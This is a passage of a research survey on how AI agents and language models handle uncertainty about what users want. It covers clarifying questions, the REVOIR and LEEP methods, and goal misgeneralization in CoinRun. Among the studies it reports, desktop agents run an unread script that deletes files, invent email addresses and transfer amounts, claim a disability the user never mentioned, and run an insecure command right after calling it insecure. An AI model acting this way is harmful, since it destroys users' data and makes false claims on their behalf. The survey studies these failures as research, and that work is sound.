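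A robot that shares control with a person does have to act on its predictions. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, describe BRACE, which keeps a Bayesian posterior over the objects a person might be reaching for. It assumes that the person is more likely to make movements that lead towards her goal. A learned policy reads the whole posterior and sets γ, the machine's share of control:

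action = (1 − γ) × person's movement + γ × machine's movement

Farhadi and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the machine should take a smaller share of control when it is less sure of the goal. They report a success rate 6.3% higher than that of existing methods. One of their two baselines is an end-to-end policy that infers the goal only implicitly, but it also differs from their method in other ways, so the gain may not come from the posterior alone.

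BRACE starts with a pretrained posterior, then uses the task reward to train both the posterior and the policy. Farhadi and colleagues report that this joint design finished tasks 23% faster than designs that infer the goal separately when the goal was very uncertain. But if the policy is too timid, for example, joint training could compensate by making the posterior overconfident. An engineer could still read the probabilities, but they might no longer be a good estimate of what the person wants.

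Explicit prediction also depends on having the right set of goals. *AvE* (2020) found that inferring the person's goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, people succeeded more often with an assistant that ignored their goals and tried to increase their empowerment, which is their ability to affect their surroundings through their own actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a model-free version of this idea and finds that it can help people in the cooking game Overcooked. Neither method needs a list of goals, so neither can make the mistake of the agent that left the coin off its list.

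*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that predicting the task explicitly is appealing because designers already know the ideal summary of the agent's experience, a posterior over tasks, so the network doesn't have to discover one. But some of these methods need information during training that the agent won't have later, such as the true goal. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) separates the belief from the policy but often lets the policy read the full history too, so it doesn't have to rely on the belief alone.

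In Minecraft the goal is a grid of blocks, so no one has to label it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by collecting written descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play a user with one of these tasks in mind, and another would judge afterward whether the assistant had completed it. They expect the assistant to learn to ask clarifying questions because it would not see the description, but they have not yet tested this.

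## Do language models keep several readings of a request open?

Chatbot users leave things unsaid, as the person building in Minecraft did. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The answer is Edmund Gwenn if the user means the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough if she means the 1994 remake. A language model has no separate variable for the user's goal, so any uncertainty about which film she means has to be in its activations or in the text it writes.

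### Why ratings of single replies favour guessing

A numerical example shows how ratings of single replies discourage clarifying questions, as Laidlaw and colleagues argue. In this example, raters choose between the replies "Edmund Gwenn" and "Which version do you mean?" Six raters in ten have the 1947 film in mind and pick the name, while the other four pick the question. If the reward model's scores predict these choices by the formula that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, the name scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that maximizes the score gives the name every time, although four users in ten wanted a different answer. Asking would have got all ten the right actor after one more short message, but the raters never see the reply that follows the question.

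Raters may also miss the ambiguity. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok et al., 2026) collects 173 questions about company accounts that have more than one defensible answer. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its apps segment. Each question has an intended reading and a default one, which a non-expert would assume. Five annotators who saw only the question and a passage from the company's filings chose the default answer 66% of the time and noticed a second defensible answer in fewer than 8% of cases. Raters like these would presumably prefer a confident figure to being asked which figure they wanted.

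### What agents do with unclear instructions

An agent that operates a computer may do damage when it guesses wrong, whereas a chatbot gives a wrong answer. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks. In thirty tasks the agent would come across harmful or private material, thirty had ambiguous or incomplete instructions, and thirty had contradictory or impossible goals. The agent received one instruction, then used the mouse and keyboard for up to 15 steps or until it declared the task done or failed.

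In one ambiguous task, the user wanted the agent to run a script that tidies the current directory. The directory contained two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. In other tasks, agents made up email addresses and transfer amounts. One agent, asked to keep a tax bill low, claimed a disability the user had never mentioned.

Another language model judged whether each agent set out to do the undesired thing and whether it succeeded. It agreed with human judges 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. The agents set out to do the undesired thing in 80.8% of all tasks and in 74.0% of the ambiguous ones, where they succeeded 42.6% of the time. On the ambiguous tasks, Claude Opus 4 set out to do it least often (56.7%) and DeepSeek-R1 most often (90.0%).

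Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour, so 74% is not an estimate of how often agents guess in ordinary work. Guessing was still a poor choice, even with no user to consult, because the agent could have opened both scripts in a step or two.

Prompting the agent to reflect before each step cut the overall rate of undesired intentions from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. Other models improved less. In one run, a user wanted to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. The model o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, named a safer setting, and said the next step, if the user still wanted to proceed, was to run the command. It then ran the insecure command in the same step, without waiting for an answer. The doubt o4-mini expressed was not usable uncertainty, because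 it did not change the model's action.

Newer agents still tend to act when a request is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents system-administration instructions that left out more and more of the user's intent. The agents acted in 72.3% of runs when the intent was clear and in 58.5% when it was least clear. Even then, the most cautious system acted in 36.4% of runs. How much damage a command could do barely affected these rates. An agent that plans with a reward posterior would ask more readily when a mistake does more harm, because the answer could prevent a larger loss.

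The kind of information that is missing matters too. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared complete instructions with versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint was missing or ambiguous. Completion fell by 57.2 percentage points for gaps in the goal and 51.3 for gaps in the context, but by only 2.1 for gaps in the constraints. Yet when information was missing rather than ambiguous, tasks with a missing constraint had the lowest overall success. This suggests that agents finished the tasks but broke the unstated constraints. An agent with no goal tends to get stuck, which the user will notice, but the user may mistake a finished task that broke a constraint for a success.

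### Asking without using the answer

In Wang and colleagues' tests, models could ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the intended reading, and most of the larger models did so often. GPT-5 asked at least one question in 98.8% of the tasks, and its questions were usually about the right kind of ambiguity. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the intended reading.

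| Model | With the filings only | With the filings and a user to question | Told the intended reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 4.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.3% | 11.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.8% | 28.9% | 91.9% |

The last column shows that the models could find the right figure once they knew which one the user wanted. They could not narrow down the readings and then commit to one. In 87% of its wrong answers, GPT-4o had refused to commit, for example by asking for the exact period after the user had already replied. Requiring GPT-5 to ask four questions lowered its score from 20.2% to 1.5%. The plain agent in Kuo and colleagues' bandit task had a similar problem.

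Some of the difficulty lies in the task. Two people with financial training got only 30.0% right on a sample of 50 questions when they could ask one yes-or-no question for each. On a sample of the same size, recent models did somewhat better than GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 5 did best with 44.0%. But it got 46.0% when it couldn't ask anything. Being able to ask questions improved the score for only five of the 16 models.

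### Ambiguity in the activations

A model that answers without asking may still have detected that the request is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of its replies. Providing relevant passages lowered the rate of clarifying questions further.

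Su and Cardie attribute the gap to training that rewards replies people find helpful. This fits the arithmetic above, but they did not vary the training to test it. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because most of these models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Mentioning possible ambiguity in the prompt may itself cause some of the doubt being measured.

Researchers can avoid this by reading the activations while the model processes an ordinary question. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models. They trained a linear classifier on one layer's activations for 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, then tested it on 1,000 of each. It was 90.7% to 97.1% accurate, depending on the model and dataset. Much of the signal was in one number in the layer's output for Mistral 7B and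 Gemma 7B, and in three numbers for Llama 3.1 8B.

They then changed the activations for ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly. Changing the three numbers in Llama made it ask for clarification or decline to answer in about half the cases. Changing the whole layer did so in 62.8% of cases on one dataset and 93.2% on the other. Changing a single number in the other two models had a smaller effect, between 11.6% and 23.8%.

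These models therefore carry a signal related to ambiguity that can affect their behavior but largely does not by default. It is less certain how closely the signal tracks ambiguity. The clear questions were versions of the ambiguous ones with details such as a year or a place added, so the classifier may partly detect the details. It transferred well between the two datasets and labelled about 89% to 98% of 1,000 ordinary trivia questions as clear, but the trivia questions may have been just as detailed as the clear ones in the datasets. Zhang and colleagues also built the change to the activations by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones on which the model had already declined or sought clarification, so the change may include a general tendency to decline as well as a response to ambiguity.

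Even a perfect signal of this type would indicate only that something is missing. A posterior would also give the possible readings, such as the 1947 film and the 1994 one, and how likely each is. The model needs that information to choose a useful question.

Wang and colleagues looked for representations of a more specific type of ambiguity in four open models. A company's revenue, for example, can depend on whether its accounts include contracts that earn money over time, and no model they tested ever asked a user about this. They report that the networks represent this type of ambiguity anyway. The evidence is weak, because they had only nine such questions and compared activations for a question alone with activations for the same question plus a clarification. The activations could differ simply because the second text is longer.

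### Training a model to ask

If the problem is that raters judge one reply at a time, they could instead judge the conversation a turn later. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) trains models on "double-turn" preferences, which take into account how the conversation continues after the user's next message. In the Santa example, raters would compare a conversation that gives every user the right actor with one that gives four users in ten the wrong actor. Models trained this way did better on question answering than models trained on the usual single-turn labels.

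Training a model to ask more questions doesn't always make its answers better. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of good questions about company accounts. After training, it asked a question in every conversation, up from 55%, and asked about the right kind of ambiguity in 69% of cases, up from 25%. The researchers don't treat the accuracy figures as reliable evidence of better answers, because information about the answers had leaked into the test.

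Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted ReflectionDPO, in which a model learns from a teacher that already knows what the user wants. Because a model that only copied this teacher would never ask questions, the method trains it to ask the ones that would have helped it match the teacher. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B asked between 2.4 and 3.3 questions per conversation, but its answers scored 0.45 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the original model answering without asking any.

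### Writing the readings down

REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' own method, leaves the model's weights alone and makes it write out its uncertainty before each turn. The method treats the conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intent is the hidden part, and approximates the posterior with a short list of weighted guesses, known as particles:

1. The language model reads the conversation and proposes several readings of the request. In the question-answering tests it proposed five, each implying a different answer.
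2. The model scores each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR divides each score by the total to get a weight. It doesn't use the probabilities the model assigns to the text, because typos and length affect them.
3. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each reading. The weighted average of these scores, minus the cost of the answer, is the value of acting now. If the user can correct mistakes, the model also simulates the correction that a user with each reading would send, and REVOIR adds the value of trying again.
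4. The model drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each reading and updates the weights. REVOIR then estimates the value of acting on the updated weights, and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise it acts.

A message's cost is zero up to a number of words that the user chooses, then rises with each extra word.

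Suppose REVOIR gives weights of 0.6 to the 1947 film, 0.3 to the 1994 remake and 0.1 to a 1973 television version. The right actor scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and a question or a correction subtracts 0.2. If the user can't correct the answer, naming Edmund Gwenn has an expected score of 0.6 and asking which version has 0.8, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct it, REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, or 0.4 here. Naming Gwenn then has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92, so REVOIR gives the name and waits. This reasoning would not apply to the two scripts, because a correction can't restore deleted files.

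Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous general-knowledge questions with a simulated user. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR scored 0.54 after asking 1.9 questions on average. ReAct, a common method in which the model reasons in text before each step but keeps no list of readings, also scored 0.54, but it asked 3.8 questions and used about a quarter as much text to decide. On Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also scored higher than ReAct when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer. When users could correct mistakes, REVOIR was the only method that needed less from them in total, counting both questions and corrections. Its scores held up when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of its requests for clarification.

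The second test was a simulated household with more than 230 objects, in which the assistant prepared meals for users with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B. With descriptions of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A policy fine-tuned with ReflectionDPO satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the descriptions, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but with about one eleventh of the questions. The fine-tuned policy's results came from an earlier paper. REVOIR had an advantage because it scored its plans with the benchmark's own formula and only had to infer the preferences. But it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could ask along the way.

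More reasoning didn't have the same effect as an explicit comparison. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. The researchers saw similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing the answer rather than deciding whether to ask.

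A model can also cover several readings without asking. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question directly, it listed the actors from the 1947, 1959, 1973 and 1994 versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat every interactive method tested on that model, including REVOIR, partly because the scoring didn't penalize extra material. This works for facts that fit in a list, but an agent that has to choose one of two scripts to run can't cover both readings this way.

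REVOIR gets its written belief about what the user wants from the same language model whose guesses it is meant to correct. The model proposes the possible readings of a request, weighs them, simulates the user, drafts the questions and judges the answers. So REVOIR adds no new information about what people mean, but it makes the model's knowledge affect the choice between asking and acting. A programmed rule uses the weighted list of readings to make that choice, even if the model's training never rewarded asking, and an engineer can read the list.

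The list also gives no weight to readings the model doesn't think of, just as the agent that listed only places gave none to the coin. It could miss the accounting question that no model raised in Wang and colleagues' tests. And because the weights are made-up scores from a language model, a reading with a weight of 0.6 isn't guaranteed to be right 60% of the time.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the goal

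Uncertainty about what a user means is within-episode uncertainty. The model encountered both films and many users in training, and it is uncertain which familiar case applies now. REVOIR's list covers only what this user might want. The rule that a good answer matches her intent is fixed, and so are the trained tendencies that produce the list.

In one of Shayegani and colleagues' impossible tasks, a user wanted a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that this was unsafe and unrealistic, then went ahead because the user had requested it. The model had understood the request, and the problem was how much weight it gave the request compared with the risk to the computer. A clarifying question about the size would not have addressed that.

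The same can happen in the coin game. Suppose every training level has a red coin and a blue coin, both at the right-hand end, and the designer wants one of them. An agent trained this way can learn to ask "Red or blue?" and pick up whichever coin the designer names. In a test level with both coins on the left, it may ask the same question, hear "blue" and run to the right-hand end. Its question was a sign of uncertainty about the colour, but training gave it no reason to be uncertain about the place.

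## Can a policy doubt a goal that its training never put in question?

The agent that asks "Red or blue?" and then runs to the wrong place has learned to doubt only what varied in training. Between 2021 and 2024, several research groups looked for ways to make an agent also doubt what stayed fixed. Most trained more than one model on the same levels and used the differences between them.

### What too few training levels hide

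In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can look through the habitat windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. After enough practice, the robot reads every map in its training zoos correctly, so training favours using the map. In new zoos, the robot will misread some maps. If it reads only 85% of them correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but it can't learn this from the training zoos.

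The map always shows where the otters are, so the task hides nothing in the usual sense. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read an unfamiliar map. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this lack of knowledge makes the task partially hidden at test time, and they call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to what the agent doesn't know. It works like this:

1. Start with a prior over complete tasks, each with its own transition probabilities and reward function.
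2. Update the prior on the training levels D to get a posterior, P(M | D), over the tasks M that remain possible.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one task from the posterior without telling the agent which.
4. Let the agent act in that task until the episode ends.

The agent's average return in this problem is

J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) × E[return | M, π]

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent's return, averaged over the posterior on tasks, equals its expected return at test time, provided that the true task was drawn from the prior. The meta-training objective has the same formula, but averages over the mix of training tasks instead of a posterior. Standard training maximizes the return on the training levels alone, as if no other task were possible.

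Because each task includes a reward function, the epistemic POMDP also covers uncertainty about goals. In the coin game, an agent that considers the two goals equally likely should ask in the test level, although asking is not the best action under either goal. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best action under uncertainty can be one that is not the best in any of the possible tasks, so solving each task separately and combining the solutions may never produce the right behaviour. They also show that a policy can be the best one in 99% of the possible tasks and still do worse on average than choosing at random, if a mistake in the other 1% is bad enough.

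A guessing game demonstrates the problem. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name its category. A correct guess ends the episode, and each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, up to a limit of 20 guesses at the same picture. After training on 10,000 pictures, a standard agent either guessed a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended. Two variants did better, one by guessing at random after its first mistake and the other by trying the categories in order from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, so the training reward did not favor the better ones.

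Suppose the agent gives "shirt" a probability of 0.8 and "coat" 0.2. If it always guesses "shirt", it averages 4 wrong guesses, because it is wrong 20 times in a row for a fifth of the pictures. If it guesses "shirt" and then "coat", it averages 0.2. An agent without a memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, so its best policy is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. It then guesses "shirt" twice as often as "coat" and averages about 0.8 wrong guesses.

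The agent that works by elimination can use its uncertainty about the category, because the categories call for different actions and a wrong guess is evidence that leads it to change its guess. But Ghosh and colleagues programmed the elimination rule and applied it to the probabilities from a separate classifier. Their agent also gets a second try, whereas the coin game ends the first time the agent goes to the wrong place.

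Randomness helps only where the agent is uncertain. In a maze with ten forks in a row and an exit at either the far left or the far right, an agent without memory should pick a side at random at the first fork and then keep to it. This gets it out half the time. If it also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the other nine forks, it gets out only about 19% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies that are somewhat random everywhere can do almost as badly in such cases as policies that choose completely at random.

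### Several networks in place of a posterior

Computing a posterior over complete tasks is impractical when the agent sees only images. Ghosh and colleagues therefore approximate it with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same job separately. Their method, LEEP, has four steps:

1. Draw several sets of levels at random from the training levels. Each set repeats some levels and omits others, and stands in for one sample from the posterior.
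2. Train one policy on each set, using PPO.
3. Combine the policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any policy gives it, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Throughout training, penalize each policy for differing from the combined one.

The loss for policy i is

L(πᵢ) = L_PPO(πᵢ) + α KL(πᵢ ‖ π_combined)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if one policy runs left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the highest probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right. After rescaling, the combined policy runs left with probability 0.53. It keeps open any action that at least one policy favours.

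Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on games from Procgen, the collection of arcade games that includes CoinRun. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game and then played levels from its full range. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, gives the average returns in the test levels after 25 million steps of training:

| Method | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
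|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 1.68 ± 0.33 |
| PPO with memory and a level predictor | 5.25 ± 0.5 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 2.74 ± 1.1 | 1.57 ± 0.3 |
| LEEP | 6.53 ± 0.12 | 3.73 ± 0.45 | 4.16 ± 0.42 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |

LEEP was clearly better on Maze and probably better on Heist. On BigFish the difference was within the noise. Ghosh and colleagues also report a gain on Dodgeball, but in these figures the two methods perform about equally. The largest difference came when Maze had only 50 training levels. PPO's test return fell during training until the agent did worse than the random policy it had started from, and LEEP avoided this decline.

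The ensemble alone doesn't explain LEEP's gain, because without the penalty for differing, it beat PPO on Maze but did not match LEEP. Averaging the policies' probabilities also gave worse results than taking the highest. In Rahme's tests on Maze, the return rose from 5.11 with one policy to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight, although the larger ensembles also needed more experience in total.

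The experiment in the middle row of the table tested whether memory would be enough. Rahme trained a recurrent network to predict which training level the agent was in, and gave its internal summary of the run to the policy. The predictions were more than 99% accurate, but the policy did no better than PPO on new levels. Memory helps in meta-training because the network has to infer a hidden task. Here nothing about the training levels was hidden, so the policy had no uncertainty to learn from.

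LEEP does not give the agent usable uncertainty about its goal. The combined policy outputs action probabilities and keeps no list of possible tasks, so an answer from the designer would have nothing to update. The goal also stayed the same in every Procgen test. In the coin game, the coin would be at the right-hand end in every random set of training levels, so drawing several sets would not separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end.

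### Caution learned from disagreement

LEEP discourages its policies from differing. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, use the differences as a warning signal. They start from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made between risk, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and ambiguity, where they aren't. A Bayes-optimal agent treats both in the same way, because it needs only an average:

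Q(a) = Σ_θ p(θ) × E[reward | θ, a]

Here θ is a possible description of the world and p(θ) is its prior probability. Suppose an agent chooses between a box of ten white marbles, each worth 0, and a box of ten blue marbles whose value it doesn't know. If its prior makes −1, 0 and +1 equally likely for a blue marble, both boxes have an expected value of 0 and it has no preference. It would treat a box whose marbles it knew to be worth −1, 0 and +1 in equal proportions the same way as the blue box.

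People tend to prefer a box whose contents they know to one whose contents they don't. As the economist Daniel Ellsberg argued, a pessimistic prior can't explain this. Suppose green marbles win and red ones lose, and someone avoids the unknown box because she suspects it holds too many red marbles. If the colours swap values, she should choose that box, but people typically still avoid it. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe an agent that behaves this way because it has several priors and evaluates each action with the prior least favourable to it. An agent could instead fall back on a fixed action, such as stopping, whenever its priors disagree too much. Critics consider such behaviour irrational, while defenders reply that it isn't sensible to act confidently on a made-up prior.

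Standard meta-training produces the Bayes-optimal agent, so Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the procedure. They first trained an ensemble of 20 networks to choose between two urns of ten marbles, where red marbles were worth −1, white 0 and green +1. They then froze the ensemble and trained a top network to choose an urn after seeing only the average and spread of the 20 networks' value estimates for each urn. Because the top network didn't see the marbles, it couldn't memorize what each colour was worth. Its training urns included blue marbles, which the ensemble had never encountered. In testing, one urn held only white marbles and the other held a mixture of red, green and yellow, a colour that neither the ensemble nor the top network had encountered.

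The more yellow marbles an urn held, the more the ensemble's estimates differed. As the number of yellow marbles rose, the top network chose the white urn more often if blue marbles had been worth −1, and the yellow marbles more often if blue ones had been worth +1 or +2. The same pattern appeared when the agents had to discover the urns' contents over 20 draws. In a small grid world, agents trained with valuable blue marbles also picked up more grey marbles, a new colour, than agents trained with harmful blue ones. Both kinds of agent still collected green marbles and avoided red ones.

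The agent's uncertainty therefore changes what it does, and it carries over to colours that were not in training. But whether the agent is bold or cautious with a new colour depends on what earlier new colours were worth, and the value of blue marbles is no evidence about the value of yellow ones. The spread of the ensemble's estimates also doesn't reliably show which doubts matter. If half the ensemble valued the coin at 1 and the other half at 7, the spread would be large even though every member would fetch the coin. Each colour also had the same value throughout training, so the networks had no opportunity to learn how to use new information about what a colour is worth.

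A designer could adapt the method to the coin game by training a top network on levels where the ensemble disagrees and where asking earns more than guessing. The top network would then learn to ask whenever the ensemble's estimates were far apart. Whether it asked in the test level would depend on whether the ensemble disagreed there.

### When every member runs right

The networks in these experiments probably disagree about yellow marbles because their weights for yellow kept their random starting values, which differed from network to network. Each colour had its own set of inputs, and the inputs for yellow were always 0 in training, so training never changed the weights attached to them. A coin on the left, by contrast, is a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. Training has already adjusted the weights that respond to coins, and it has pushed them in the same direction in every network.

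The tiny policy from earlier, with one weight for the place signal and one for the coin signal, shows the effect. Suppose we train an ensemble of four such policies from different starting weights until each runs right in 98% of training runs. The table gives each policy's probability of running right in the test level, for two network designs.

| Starting weights (place, coin) | Coin signal half as strong as the place signal | Both signals equally strong |
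|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| −0.5, −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

In the first design, all four policies run to the right, so a rule that triggers a question when they disagree would rarely trigger one. In the second, the policies differ enough to trigger a question. Whether the ensemble disagrees depends on how strongly its networks respond to coins. Real networks seem to resemble the first design. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level whatever their random seed, so an ensemble of them would mostly have agreed.

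Agreement between the policies is not evidence that the right-hand end is the correct goal. Training would have produced the same four policies if the designer had wanted the coin, and a hundred policies would be no better evidence than four. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that the training levels left a choice open, although it doesn't show which option the designer meant.

### Reward functions that differ on purpose

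If networks trained on the same levels tend to share a bias, a designer can train them to differ. Armstrong and colleagues did this for CoinRun with their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and learned which situations gave a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It mostly moved right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE used images from both sets of levels to produce two reward functions that fitted the training rewards equally well, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

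ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how it finds the two functions. They cite a published method with a similar purpose, DivDis, which trains a network with several outputs. Each output has to fit the labelled examples, and the method penalizes the outputs for carrying information about each other on unlabelled examples.

The new images contain no evidence about which goal is correct, so the odds between the goals stay the same. But they include cases where the two reward functions give different rewards, which the training levels couldn't provide. Armstrong and colleagues trained one agent to maximize the average of the two functions, and it collected the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 test levels. For a second agent, a person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each function, and picked the one that showed the correct goal. That agent then trained for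 another 100,000 steps on the chosen function and collected the coin in 71.70% of the levels. The standard agent collected it in 59.13%.

An agent that plans for the average of two reward functions in effect uses a reward posterior that gives each one even odds. It did better in CoinRun because an agent can often pick up the coin on its way to the end. In the coin game, the two goals lie in opposite directions, so the average reward is 0 either way and averaging doesn't help. Even in CoinRun, the person's answer helped more than averaging did.

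By the three tests, this method's uncertainty is the most usable in this section. The two reward functions distinguish the goals, one answer settles which is correct, and the answer changes what the agent does. But the uncertainty is in the pair of reward functions, which an engineer can inspect, and the trained policy has none. The researchers decided when to ask, and the policy needed more training before it could act on the answer. Before the agent is deployed, the method needs images of levels where the goals lead to different behavior, though it doesn't need a reliable reward in those levels, unlike the remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed in 2025. If a setting has more than two plausible goals, both functions could be wrong.

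### Asking for help on internal signals

A simpler approach would be a programmed rule that acts on signs of doubt in a single trained policy, if the policy gives any. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They used PPO to train one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a rule triggered a request for help, the expert chose the action for that step.

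Five of the rules looked at the probabilities the agent gave to its actions, or at the raw scores (called logits) from which the network computes those probabilities. The agent asked for help in any of these cases:

- its most likely action had a low probability
- its most likely action had a low logit
- the action it had chosen had a low probability
- the action it had chosen had a low logit
- its probabilities were spread widely over the actions, as measured by their entropy

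Trinh and colleagues recorded each signal during the training levels to decide what counted as low or wide. The agent could then ask for help, for example, whenever its highest probability was below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training.

The agent collected the coin more often with each of the five rules than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely, and no rule was significantly better than the others. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to a coin in the middle of a level, which never happened in training. In the coin game, asking at the right-hand end would be too late, because the level ends there.

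The timing makes sense if the signals measure doubt about the next step rather than about the goal. A policy that has learned to run right has an obvious next step until it reaches the wall, wherever the coin is. At the wall, it can't run any further, and the level hasn't ended as it always did in training. The thresholds also support this explanation. With the threshold set to flag the lowest 20% of training values, the policy asked for help in close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and the rates at other thresholds matched in the same way. If the new coin positions had made the policy much less certain overall, it would have asked more often.

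A policy could still show a small sign of doubt. In the tiny policy with the weaker coin signal, the probability of running right falls from 0.98 in training levels to 0.92 in the test level, so a rule that triggers a question below 0.95 would detect the change. But the tiny policy has no other source of uncertainty. In CoinRun, lava and monsters change the action probabilities from one step to the next, and a dip this small would be hard to notice among those changes.

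Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unfamiliar observations directly with Deep-SVDD, a method that learns to fit representations of the training observations inside the smallest possible sphere, then scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. It barely improved on the five rules when applied to the raw images, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels. It worked better on the activations of the policy's second-to-last layer and asked for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no connection between its requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle.

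At equal rates of asking, an agent that asked for help at random clearly beat the five rules and did about as well as the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many of them came early in the level, when the expert could still steer the agent to the coin. The improvement from asking therefore mostly reflects the expert's skill, and the signals added little or no information about when help was needed.

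To find out how well a rule could possibly do, they trained two more networks on the new levels themselves, with the reward available. Each network decided at every step whether to use the agent's action or the expert's. One saw the raw image, and the other saw only the agent's second-to-last layer. Both did far better than the other methods, but they asked at different times:

| Input to the network that decides | Share of steps with a request when the coin is present | Share of steps with a request when it is absent |
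|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's second-to-last layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first network had learned to ask when a coin was in view. The second asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, rather than in response to the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, so no rule based only on that state could detect a coin in the wrong place.

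This conclusion may be too strong. The test covers only one layer near the output, and earlier layers may contain information that does not reach it. Langosco and colleagues' results suggested that the coin weakly attracted their agents. Mini and colleagues' maze network did track the cheese, but the cheese had moved around in training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so a network could earn the full reward without detecting it.

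The signals aren't usable uncertainty about the goal. They don't distinguish a coin in the wrong place from a difficult jump. The agent acts differently after a request, but only because a programmed rule hands control to the expert for one step. The agent doesn't learn from the expert's action, so if the expert turns back towards a coin, the agent may resume running right on the next step. Trinh and colleagues suggest longer periods of help, and agents that learn from the help they receive. Their study also has no penalty for asking, so it doesn't show whether the extra coins would be worth the expert's time.

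## Can an outside observer compute the posterior that the policy lacks?

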